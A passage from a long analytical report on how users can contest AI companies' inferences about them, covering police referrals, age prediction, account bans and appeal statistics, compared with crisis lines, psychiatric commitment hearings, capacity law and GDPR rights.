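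Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer a correction after a referral. A useful correction would be fairly simple. The company would write to the agency it had informed, explain what it now believed, attach the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, and send the user a copy. In the Brazilian and Korean cases, the FBI would have to pass the correction on to the other agencies that hold the information. Some police forces would keep the original report, but they would at least have the correction with it.

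A correction would help the company too. Anthropic may have learned something about how its users joke from the San Francisco man's case, but only if someone compared the flag with what the police found. Without that comparison, the same joke could lead to another police visit.

### How crisis lines decide to send help

Crisis lines have faced a similar problem for much longer, since their counsellors sometimes send emergency services to callers who don't want them. The American 988 line tells its counsellors to seek the caller's cooperation first and to choose the least intrusive response that will keep the person safe. As a last resort, they may send help without consent if the caller's life is in imminent danger and the caller can't or won't take steps to stay safe. The line has said that fewer than 2% of its contacts involve emergency services, sometimes with the caller's consent.

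988 takes millions of contacts a year, so if even 1% led to visits, there would be tens of thousands, far more than OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter. But people contact 988 because they or someone they know may be in crisis, so the share in crisis is much higher than among ChatGPT's users. A crisis counsellor's decision to request a visit is therefore more likely to be right than an equally careful decision by OpenAI to refer a user.

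The counsellor can also ask the caller whether he has taken anything, where he is and whether someone could stay with him that night. His answers may remove the need for a visit, so in effect he can contest the inference before anyone acts on it. An AI company's reviewer reads the user's conversation with the AI but never asks the user anything.

Many people still fear these visits, including a user who told Tang and colleagues that she avoided 988. Trans Lifeline, a crisis line run by and for transgender people, won't send emergency services without the caller's consent, partly because its callers may have good reason to fear the police. Some callers will die under this policy who would have survived with a visit, but it may also save people who would otherwise have called nobody. A caller who thinks a counsellor was wrong to send the police can complain to the centre that took the call,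 but too late to prevent the visit.

In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos by people who might be suicidal, and its reviewers could ask local emergency services to check on them. It did not use the software in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported that the system had helped responders reach about 3,500 people. Neither that figure nor OpenAI's 200 referrals shows how many people needed a visit.

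### Whether the law should require reports

After Tumbler Ridge, some people in Canada called for a law requiring AI companies to report violent threats to the police. One reason for such a law is that OpenAI decided in private not to make a report, and eight people later died. Another is that a company that depends on users' trust may be reluctant to report them, and the public has no say in its threshold for reporting. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material they find.

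Diab argues that an AI company has to interpret language and predict what a person will do, whereas a bank can see that somebody has moved money in a strange way. Many people write about violence in novels, games and angry messages. Even professionals who assess threats find such predictions hard, and they also consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons. A company that can be penalized for failing to report, but not for reporting needlessly, will report too much.

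In an invented example, reviewers look at 2,000 worrying accounts in a quarter, and 40 belong to people who would commit serious violence. If the company uses its own judgement, it might report 200 accounts, including 30 of those 40. If the law punishes it for missing a dangerous person, it might report 1,500, including 38 of the 40.

The new law leads to eight more reports about dangerous people and 1,292 more about harmless ones. The extra reports are worthwhile only if a correct report does at least 160 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. This may be true if a mistaken report leads to a short talk at the door and a correct one prevents a murder, but it is much less plausible if some mistaken reports lead to 54 days in custody. The police would also have to sort through 1,500 reports to find the 38 about dangerous people, and might reach some of those people later than they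 would have with 200 reports.

Diab also expects people to confide less in chatbots if they believe that anything they write could reach the police.

One compromise would have companies report to an independent body of trained threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on. Canada handles suspicious bank transactions this way. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce overreporting and make decisions more accountable, but objects that it would still be working with fragments of language. He prefers voluntary standards that governments negotiate with each company.

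That objection depends on what information the body could see. At Tumbler Ridge the police knew about the guns and the mental-health crises, and OpenAI knew about the conversations, but neither knew about all three. A body that could consult police and health records would be much better placed to judge than either, although many people would reasonably dislike giving it that power. It could also contact the user, which a company's reviewers don't do, and hear an appeal without having been threatened or having made the report.

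*Between 988 and 911*, a policy report on violent planning in chatbots, would limit police referrals to credible, specific and imminent threats that a person has reviewed. Companies could decide how to handle worrying material that isn't clearly illegal, and might direct some people to 988 instead of the police. They would have to publish and follow an escalation policy, but would have no general duty to monitor users. OpenAI loosened its own criteria because a dangerous user may leave out the specifics. Requiring a specific threat might therefore have spared the nurse a visit, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter might also have gone unreported.

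*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a paper from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also recommends that Canada regulate chatbots, with required risk assessments, openness about safety procedures and independent enforcement. But it cautions against starting with a duty to report, because of the effect on privacy and on rights under the Canadian Charter, the country's constitutional bill of rights.

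Without waiting for a law, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026, asking them to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they also want chatbots to enter a crisis protocol when a user shows an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. They want the protocol to stay in place even if the user reframes the conversation or describes it as role-play.

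The prosecutors have a good reason for this, since people do use invented stories to get around safeguards. But the protocol would also make the chatbot disregard true explanations. If a crime writer whose character buys a gun told the chatbot that it had misread her, it would have to ignore her. That may be tolerable if the protocol only withholds advice about guns. If the protocol could also lead to a police report, the human reviewer should have to read her explanation before deciding.

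## Age checks and account bans: the appeals that AI companies already run

OpenAI referred about 200 users to the police in one quarter. AI companies restrict and close accounts far more often, and they do run appeals for those decisions. Most of these appeals don't concern a user's state of mind. But an age check starts much like an adverse inference, with software drawing a conclusion about someone from her messages and habits.

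### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, whatever birth date they gave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day she is active and her patterns of use. The November version of OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics she talks about. If OpenAI isn't confident about her age, it treats her as a teenager.

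Her account stays open, but ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, unhealthy dieting advice and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Since August, OpenAI has placed these users in a separate teen version (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It reminds them to take breaks and can steer someone who seems to want a quick homework answer towards guided study, which might irritate an adult taking evening classes.

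If a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI emails her and shows her a prompt to verify her age. She can also look up her age category in the settings. To leave the teen version, she verifies her age through Persona, an identity-checking firm, which asks for a live selfie or a government document, and in Italy may ask for both. Persona sends OpenAI only her date of birth or an age estimate, and deletes the selfie or document within seven days. If she passes, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

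When OpenAI predicts users' ages, they learn of the inference, can correct it and keep the benefit of the correction. They get much less when ChatGPT switches models over a sensitive message. Even with age prediction, though, OpenAI doesn't offer to tell users which signals led to a wrong prediction. It also suggests that users who don't want their age predicted verify it, which means giving Persona an image of their face or passport. They can object by email instead, but OpenAI doesn't promise to stop predicting their age.

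### How Claude's age checks differ

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so an adult it mistakes for a minor loses her whole account. In December 2025 Anthropic said that its classifiers flag users who say they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs in conversation that a user is underage.

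SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic can now ask existing users to prove their age if there are signs that they are under 18. Users submit a selfie, from which software estimates their age, or a scan of a passport or driving licence to Yoti, an outside firm. Anthropic uses another firm, Persona, for separate identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these require an original, physical government photo ID and sometimes a selfie. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can view them through Persona when it reviews an appeal.

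In May 2026, a visually impaired Claude user in Colorado received an email from Anthropic about signs that a child had used the account. Seamus (2026) described the problem in *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind and partially sighted Apple users. The face scan kept failing to determine an age, and Seamus had no identity document yet and believed that the link would expire within 28 days. By late November a state ID had worked, after a struggle to frame it in the phone's camera and to scan a code from a second device. Seamus attends a school with dormitories and doesn't mention an age, so Anthropic may have been right in May, but a blind adult could have had the same trouble with the camera.

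In some American states, new laws require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with developers, so Anthropic sometimes relies on an age it didn't estimate. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* tells users that the company can't change this information and refers them to Apple or Google. If they belong to a family group, a parent may have entered the wrong age years ago.

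### How often the age estimates are wrong

OpenAI published no error rates when it launched age prediction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate, millions of teenagers could miss the protections meant for them.

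The system may also be slow. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a Common Sense Media test in which people with adult accounts posed as teenagers. They sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI's separate system for setting the age category never moved the accounts to the teen version. Similarly, when a user disputes an adverse inference in the chat, Claude or ChatGPT may accept her explanation while a classifier continues to flag her.

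No comparable figure exists for adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports "more than a few" such cases among adult subscribers, and suggests that new accounts and late-night use may contribute. Many of these subscribers minded the restrictions less than having to give a selfie or an ID to lift them. Claude users raised similar objections in June, when Anthropic changed its privacy policy. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* notes that the policy covers facial geometry and doesn't define the "certain circumstances" in which the company may ask for verification. Some users distrust Persona in particular. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that researchers had found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists,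 and that Discord dropped a plan to use it.

Even so, age flags are probably right much more often than crisis flags, because teenagers are much more common than people in crisis. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users, of whom 100 million are minors, and a detector catches 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 1% of the adults. It flags 88 million minors and 7 million adults, so its positive predictive value is about 93%. The detector in the earlier example of a million users also wrongly flagged 1% of well people, but its positive predictive value was 12%. The real figure for age would be lower than 93%, since many teenagers state their age honestly and OpenAI doesn't need to guess it. The 7 million wrongly flagged adults would still need a way to regain adult access.

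### A passport for age, and nothing like it for sanity

The nurse, who writes at dawn, could easily end up in ChatGPT's teen version. She would be annoyed, but she could settle the dispute over her age with her passport, which an authority with no interest in the matter issued before the dispute began. Like the shop customer's receipt, the passport doesn't depend on her reasoning, so the circularity problem doesn't arise.

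A selfie is weaker evidence because the software that reads it also only estimates age, though it uses different information. Night shifts may affect the nurse's appearance, but they would not make her look fifteen.

She has no document that proves she is thinking clearly. The closest thing is a breathalyser, but few people own one, it detects only alcohol, and a company couldn't easily tell who had blown into it. Her state of mind can also change. OpenAI can stop predicting her age after one successful check because her date of birth is fixed, but proof that she was well in March would be poor evidence about June.

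The best substitute is probably a letter from a clinician who has examined her. The clinician could write that they found no sign of mania and that she understands what resigning would involve. But an appointment may take weeks and cost money, and the letter would describe her on the day of the examination, not the night of the flag. She would also give up a good deal of privacy, because disproving a guess about her health would mean giving an AI company a medical opinion, perhaps the first anyone has written about her mind. An outside firm could limit what the company learns by checking the letter and reporting only whether it was satisfactory, although the firm would then hold the medical information.

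A relative could answer the same day and would know what is normal for her. But she would have to tell the relative that software had flagged her state of mind, and give the company the relative's name. Relatives also have their own interests. The cousin wants to sell her the bakery, and a mother who hates the plan might sincerely report that her daughter isn't herself.

The nurse could instead talk to the assistant again after some sleep, without involving anyone else. The company would have to keep a record of its doubt until then, and perhaps the conversation that raised it, for comparison. It should delete the record if the second conversation removes the doubt. But the same system might judge both conversations.

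*D*, the harm of wrongly doubting the nurse, includes whatever she has to give up to prove herself. Proving her age usually takes a selfie, but proving her mental state could take a medical record or an awkward call to her mother. This raises the action threshold for any response that she can undo only with such proof. Asking for a doctor's letter before drafting her resignation would be absurd, but if a company had closed her account over a supposed breakdown, she might be glad of the chance to send one.

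### How many banned users win their appeals

Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. It gave the same figures for earlier half-years in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded numbers:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
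|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain either change alongside the figures. Its detection may have become less accurate, or its reviewers more generous. Anthropic also began checking identities and ages that spring, and a user who can send a passport should win an appeal more easily than one who can only say that Anthropic misunderstood her. Reversal rates for each kind of ban would show whether these checks helped raise the success rate.

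Neither percentage is the rate of wrong bans. People who appeal are not a random sample of the people Anthropic bans. Someone with a hundred spam accounts will probably open new ones instead of appealing, while a wrongly banned user may not see the email or think an appeal is worth the trouble. Reviewers can also reject good appeals and accept bad ones. Some of the reversed bans may date from an earlier period.

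If every reversal corrects a real mistake, then:

wrong bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed in early 2026 and 90% of them won, the 42,000 reversals would imply about 93,000 wrong bans, or 0.8% of all bans. If only 5% appealed and half of those won, there would be about 1.7 million wrong bans, or 15%. Both estimates are compatible with Anthropic's figures. The company could find out which is closer by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

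A company may also correct mistakes without an appeal. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an employee explains that the company resolved a mass suspension of accounts with a general fix. Corrections like that might never appear in a count of successful appeals.

Most of Anthropic's bans surely have nothing to do with anyone's state of mind. The reasons it gives are repeated violations of its usage policy, use from an unsupported country, breaches of its terms and being under 18. A ban for a violent threat can depend on whether the user meant it, as it did for the man in San Francisco, but Anthropic doesn't publish the number of such bans. The appeal figures therefore show that a company can handle hundreds of thousands of appeals in six months, but not how well its reviewers would judge a user's state of mind.

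### What an appellant learns and can send

A banned Claude user appeals through a form that she can open only while logged in to the banned account. Anthropic lists its general reasons for bans on its help page and says its safeguards team can investigate further. She can usually export her data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. A user who has received only a warning contests it by email.

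A suspended user may not know what she is accused of. In *None-US Claude users*, one user complains that Anthropic didn't identify the date, conversation or topic behind the suspension, and that the export returned almost nothing. The user could only guess that the cause was using the Fable model from outside the United States. Someone banned over a misread joke would need the conversation even more, because the surrounding messages might be her best evidence.

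In its help article on deactivated accounts, OpenAI tells banned users to appeal through the link in the ban email or an online form, and to include their account details and any relevant context about how they used the service. If someone else may have used the account, OpenAI also asks for the dates and any unfamiliar card charges. The dates and charges could settle a dispute over a stolen password, but a user who was joking can only explain the context.

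OpenAI promises little about its appeals process in *Transparency & content moderation*. It "may" notify the user with its reasons and "may" reassess the decision in light of what she sends, but it commits to reversing the action if her appeal succeeds. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in the CVs of cybersecurity candidates. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and refused to consider another. The recruiter suspected that no human had read the appeal. A standard message doesn't prove that, but a sentence about the CVs would have removed the suspicion.

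OpenAI also publishes less than Anthropic about the results. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide figures for government requests and child-safety reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. ChatGPT users therefore can't tell from the worldwide figures how often appeals succeed. European platform law requires OpenAI to report on complaints within the EU. The company counts warnings as suspensions in those reports, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so the suspension totals overstate how many people lost access.

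## Commitment hearings and capacity law: how courts let people contest a judgement about their own mind

Psychiatric patients can't prove their state of mind with a document any more than an AI assistant's users can, but courts have long let them dispute what doctors conclude about it. A court can require the doctors to prove their case to someone independent and give the patient a lawyer whose reasoning nobody has questioned, though it can't make the patient's own reasoning trustworthy.

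### How sure a court has to be

Police in Texas arrested Frank Addington in December 1975 for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He had been in such hospitals many times. At a six-day jury trial, the state described his delusions, threats and assaults, and two psychiatrists testified that he had schizophrenia and was probably dangerous. Addington accepted the facts and conceded that he was ill, arguing only that the state had no substantial basis for calling him dangerous. This was a sensible defence for him because the jury could consider it without trusting his account of anything.

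The jury committed Addington anyway, and he appealed over how certain the jury had to be. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court chose among three standards of proof. In an ordinary dispute about money, the claim only has to be more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as accusations of fraud.

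The court found the ordinary civil standard too low because it divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides, while a wrongly committed person loses far more than the state does. Under that standard, a jury might commit someone over "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct", even though everybody behaves oddly at times. In the threshold formula, the civil standard is a threshold of 50%, which is right only if wrongly doubting someone is as bad as wrongly trusting them. The court gave no percentage for "clear and convincing". If it means 75%, wrongly committing someone counts as three times as bad as wrongly releasing them.

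Addington wanted the state to meet the criminal standard of proof, beyond a reasonable doubt. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted, but the court refused to apply this reasoning fully to commitment. Unlike a guilty person who goes free, a person with a severe untreated illness may be suffering badly, so the court denied that it is much better for an ill person to go free than for a well person to be committed. It also expected mistaken commitments to be discovered, since doctors keep observing the patient and relatives keep taking an interest. It doubted that a state could ever prove to the criminal standard that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis depends so heavily on interpretation.

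That last reason seems weak. Psychiatrists' uncertainty about whether a man is dangerous is at least as good a reason to leave him alone as to require less certainty. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a later article on the case, argues that the court should have required the criminal standard, as about a dozen American jurisdictions already did. The point about correcting mistakes is better, but it doesn't carry over to AI companies, because nobody at OpenAI sees the nurse every morning and her family may never hear about the flag.

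The court also admitted that the wording might make little difference to jurors, and it knew of no study comparing all three standards. English tribunals use the ordinary civil standard when they review a detention.

### An unwise decision and an inability to decide

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs whether someone can make a decision for themselves. The UK Supreme Court explained the Act's rules in *A Local Authority v JB*, a 2021 case about whether an autistic man had the capacity to decide to have sexual relations. The law presumes that a person has capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and then prove the claim on the balance of probabilities. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity.

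The judgment describes three ways of testing capacity. Under an outcome test, a person fails if the assessor finds her decision foolish. Under a status test, the result depends on a category such as her age or diagnosis. The Act instead uses a functional test, based on whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in making the decision, and communicate her choice. If she can't do one of these, the court then asks whether an impairment of her mind or brain is the reason.

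An assistant that doubts the nurse because she wants to swap a hospital job for a bakery is applying an outcome test. Under a functional test, it would ask whether she knows when her salary would stop and what would happen if the bakery failed. She could answer those questions at five in the morning, and her answers wouldn't have to show that the bakery was a good buy. The assistant also couldn't insist on a flawless business plan. The Supreme Court held that assessors mustn't demand a more refined analysis than people of full capacity normally carry out, and few people who change careers do much analysis.

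Capacity is also assessed for one decision at one time. If two sleepless nights really had left the nurse unable to think through resigning, that would be a reason to return to the letter after she had slept. It would not justify doubting her questions about a child's fever, or anything she wrote the following week. When an AI company marks a whole account as belonging to a vulnerable user, it is applying something closer to a status test.

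The requirement that a person be able to use or weigh information is the hardest to apply fairly. It is needed because someone with anorexia, for example, may understand that she could die and still be unable to act on that knowledge. But an assessor who dislikes a decision can usually claim that the person didn't weigh the facts properly, which in effect brings back the outcome test.

The Act also leaves a large gap, because a separate law, the Mental Health Act 1983, lets English hospitals detain people who have capacity and treat them against their wishes. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), administers the second opinions that such treatment eventually requires. Its annual report, *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* (2026), reports 405 requests for second opinions about detained patients on medication whom staff had recorded as able to consent but refusing.

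### What a review tribunal provides

Suppose doctors detain the nurse for assessment, which can last up to 28 days. She has 14 days to apply to a mental health tribunal. Under Tribunal rule 37, the hearing must start within ten days of her application, and she must get at least three working days' notice. Patients detained for treatment usually wait up to two months, according to the government guide *After you apply*.

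The nurse gets a free lawyer whatever she earns. The Law Society (2022) stresses that human rights law requires this representation to be effective, so the lawyer must do more than attend. Before the hearing, she receives the reports by her doctor, the ward nurses and the social workers so she can check the facts and prepare questions. She can also commission a report from an independent psychiatrist. The tribunal's doctor examines her too, unless she declines.

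The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Mental Health Tribunal Hearing* explains what happens next. A judge, a psychiatrist and a specialist in mental health hear the case, none of them connected to the hospital. The nurse's lawyer questions the staff. The nurse can give evidence but doesn't have to, so she can contest the doctors' reasoning without explaining her own. The panel usually announces its decision the same day and sends written reasons within three days.

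Under the *Mental Health Act 1983*, a tribunal must discharge a detained patient unless it is satisfied that the patient has a mental disorder serious enough to warrant detention, and that detention is justified for the patient's health or safety or to protect other people. Until 2001 the patient had the burden of proof, and a tribunal had to discharge a patient only if it was satisfied that the grounds for detention were not met. The Court of Appeal held that this breached the right to liberty, and the government changed the law. Mental Health Law Online's *Standard and burden of proof (MHT)* also describes a 2015 ruling that a tribunal must base its predictions of risk on facts it has found, not unproven allegations.

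A dispute with a chatbot about a letter doesn't require all of these procedures, but AI companies could easily adopt some of them, such as showing the user the evidence before her appeal and giving her specific reasons afterwards.

Some patients are too ill, frightened or sedated to use their right to apply to a tribunal, so hospitals have to refer some cases themselves. In *IN v St Andrews Healthcare*, a patient hadn't applied in his first six months, so the hospital referred his case to the tribunal, whose staff appointed a lawyer for him. The CQC is still concerned that hospitals are unlawfully detaining too many people, especially older patients and those who lack the capacity to understand their rights.

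The Mental Health Act 2025 will bring that automatic referral forward to three months and give patients detained for assessment 21 days to apply (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Most of the Act is not yet in force, and the law firm Kennedys expects the first major phase in 2027 (*The UK Mental Health Act 2025*).

Further appeals can come too late. In *CB v Dorset Healthcare University NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, declined to set aside a tribunal's decision because the patient was no longer under the Act and setting it aside "would serve no purpose". A former patient might still want the decision set aside because it stays in her records. A user who got her account back months ago could likewise object to a flag that is still on record.

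### How often patients win

The CQC publishes the tribunal's results. The percentages in the last row are calculated from its figures for April 2024 to March 2025:

| | Detained for assessment | Detained for treatment | Restricted patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,326 | 15,842 | 3,167 | 29,335 |
| Withdrawn | 1,244 | 3,715 | 1,010 | 5,969 |
| Discharged by a clinician before the hearing | 3,662 | 5,652 | 9 | 9,323 |
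| Discharged by the tribunal | 621 | 421 | 589 | 1,631 |
| Not discharged | 5,185 | 8,761 | 1,380 | 15,326 |
| Share of tribunal decisions that discharged the patient | 11% | 5% | 30% | 10% |

Restricted patients are mostly people whom a criminal court has sent to hospital under special controls. The tribunal usually discharges them with conditions, so their 30% isn't comparable with the rest. (The CQC's own text gives 37% for this group, which doesn't match its table.)

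The tribunal decides whether the patient meets the grounds for detention on the day of the hearing, not whether the doctors were right to detain her, so the figures don't show that doctors are right nine times out of ten. A woman whom doctors rightly detained on the 1st may be well by the 15th, and the tribunal will discharge her although nobody made a mistake. Another patient may have been well on arrival and deteriorated on the ward, and the tribunal may keep her detained although the original decision was wrong. The tribunal can also make mistakes, and it relies heavily on evidence from the staff who want to keep the patient.

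The clinicians' discharges are even harder to interpret. Clinicians discharged nearly six patients before a hearing for each one the tribunal discharged. Many of these patients had presumably recovered, and some hospitals needed the beds. But a doctor who must defend a detention to a judge also has a reason to reconsider it, so the prospect of a hearing may free more people than the hearings do. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly doctors discharge similar patients who do and don't apply for a hearing.

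Anthropic's users won 10.6% of their appeals in early 2026, coincidentally almost the same share as these patients. Neither number is an error rate. To estimate the error rate for detentions, somebody independent would have to examine a random sample of patients, including those who never applied, within a day or two of their detention.

The second opinions come closer to that kind of check, because they don't depend on the patient making an application. Independent psychiatrists approved 79% of treatment plans unchanged and altered or refused the rest. They were reviewing the treatment and not the detention, so their results show how often a second doctor wanted to treat the patient differently, usually only slightly. Over a quarter of the requests were cancelled, most often because the patient had already left hospital.

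### When denial counts as a symptom

Some people with a serious mental illness don't believe they are ill. Doctors call this lack of insight, or anosognosia, a word the neurologist Joseph Babinski coined in 1914 for stroke patients who were unaware of their paralysis. The psychologist Xavier Amador and others have argued that unawareness in schizophrenia is a symptom of the illness rather than stubbornness. Estimates vary with the measure, but roughly half of people with schizophrenia have a marked lack of insight. It is also common in mania.

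A patient's denial of illness is not evidence that they are ill, just as a user's objection to an AI assistant's flag is not evidence that the flag was right. Suppose nine in ten people on a ward need to be there. If half of those people deny being ill, and so does everyone who is there by mistake, a denial should lower the panel's estimate that a patient needs to be there from 90% to 82%.

Clinicians can also measure insight in a way that assumes the patient is ill. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David divided insight into recognising that one is ill, relabelling unusual experiences as symptoms, and accepting treatment. The scheme is useful for patients who are ill, but a patient who correctly rejects a wrong diagnosis would score badly on all three parts.

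*JB* is an example of an expert overestimating what a refusal shows. A psychologist reported that JB's "lack of insight into his risks" and refusal to accept any need to change meant he wasn't ready for treatment. The local authority arranged treatment anyway. He attended every session and his motivation reportedly increased, although the work was still at an early stage.

The best-known evidence that hospitals misread sane people is much less reliable than its fame suggests. In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy people had been admitted to 12 American hospitals after complaining of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". He said they behaved normally once admitted, but stayed for 19 days on average, and staff treated ordinary acts such as taking notes as part of their illness. Another hospital heard about this and challenged Rosenhan to send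 it impostors. Its staff became confident that 41 of 193 new patients were faking, but Rosenhan said he had sent none.

The journalist Susannah Cahalan, whom doctors had once misdiagnosed with a psychiatric illness when her brain was inflamed, investigated the study for her 2019 book *The Great Pretender*. She found Rosenhan's own hospital record, which showed that he had reported far more than three words. He had also told the doctor that he was suicidal and had put copper pots over his ears to keep out the noise, so it was reasonable to admit him. Cahalan could trace only two other volunteers. One of them had liked his hospital, and Rosenhan had left out his results. She suspected that Rosenhan had invented some of the other volunteers.

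Rosenhan's study is not a sound basis for estimating how often hospitals wrongly detain people. The evidence for his challenge to the other hospital also rests on his word, but it is believable that staff who fear one kind of mistake would start making the opposite one.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little weight. Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in 2017 that psychiatric patients are especially exposed to it, because people expect them to be irrational and so discount even ordinary statements, such as a complaint about pain. Psychiatrists call one version of this mistake, in which a clinician takes a true story for a delusion, the "Martha Mitchell effect", after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general. Many people dismissed her as unstable when she talked about what turned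 out to be Watergate.

The psychiatrists Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim replied in 2023 that most of these accusations are unfounded. They argued that psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them and already have a duty to take it seriously, and that disbelieving a patient with good reason is not prejudice. They also worried that clinicians afraid to disbelieve anyone would treat people worse.

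A doctor surely needn't believe every patient equally, but a good reason to doubt one of a patient's beliefs often doesn't justify doubting another. A man who thinks his neighbours control the weather may still be right about the nurse's rota or about being given the wrong tablets, and somebody can check the rota and the chart.

### Deciding beforehand how to treat a later objection

A person can also settle some of these questions while she is well by writing a psychiatric advance directive. She can record her wishes about treatment and name someone to speak for her, a much larger role than that of a contact who only receives alerts. The most demanding kind is a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders. A woman with bipolar disorder might write that the hospital should admit her if she stops sleeping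 and starts giving away money, even if she insists she is fine. The Netherlands has legally allowed such directives since 2008.

In a British online survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues, 82% of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who answered were in favour of self-binding, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill. People who answer such surveys may be unusually keen on planning. But in an American trial that Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published in 2006, only 3% of patients who just received information about directives completed one, compared with 61% of those who had help from a trained person.

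Trials have had mixed results on whether the documents reduce compulsory admissions. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues found no significant effect in a trial of 569 patients in England, which tested crisis plans that patients wrote with their clinicians. In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues, peer workers who had been mentally ill themselves helped people write directives. After a year, 27% of that group had been compulsorily admitted, compared with 40% of the others. The peer workers' support may explain part of the difference. Neither trial tested self-binding, so they don't show whether people are later glad to have been overruled.

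The main objection is that the woman protesting in the hospital is a person too, and she is the one who will be locked up. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, raised similar worries about Ulysses contracts in 1984. People are normally free to change their minds, and the woman may have learned something since she signed, such as how much she hated the ward. If she still has the capacity to decide, her latest decision should count. If she has lost it, the directive is a better guide to her values than a stranger's guess, though her fear and distress are still reasons to choose the gentlest treatment that would work.

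Someone therefore has to decide whether she has lost capacity, and she may dispute that decision too. A directive can make the dispute easier to settle by naming signs that other people can check. For example, it could say "when I have slept under four hours for three nights and spent more than £1,000" instead of "when I'm manic", which leaves the whole judgement to the assessor. The signs also have to suit the person. The nurse works night shifts, so she would be unwise to rely on sleep alone.

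## Legal rights to challenge an automated inference

The laws that might help someone whom a chatbot has misjudged mostly concern credit scores, social media posts and hiring software. They also tend not to cover small harms, so the nurse needs a more serious complaint than unwanted advice to rest. Suppose she lives in Dublin, and a company's software infers mania from her message about the bakery, marks her account and suspends it before any person has read the message. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes suspending people for apparent mania. The example favours her, because a milder response would give her fewer rights.

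### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a user rights against the company that holds their data. An inference about the user is personal data, and an inference about their mental health is health data, which gets extra protection. The company has one month to answer a request to exercise these rights, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

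| GDPR article | What the nurse could demand | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 15, access | A copy of the flag, and the names of those who received it | The company can only send what it has recorded |
| 16, correction | A change to anything inaccurate, or a note adding what is missing | The company may call the flag an opinion |
| 18, restriction | A halt to using the flag while the company checks its accuracy | The company can still use it to protect another person |
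| 19, notification | A message about the correction to everyone who received the flag | The police may not count as recipients |
| 21, objection | An end to the use of her data for this purpose | The company can refuse if it has compelling reasons, such as safety |
| 22, automated decisions | A review by a person, and a chance to give her side and contest the decision | It covers only significant decisions that software makes alone |

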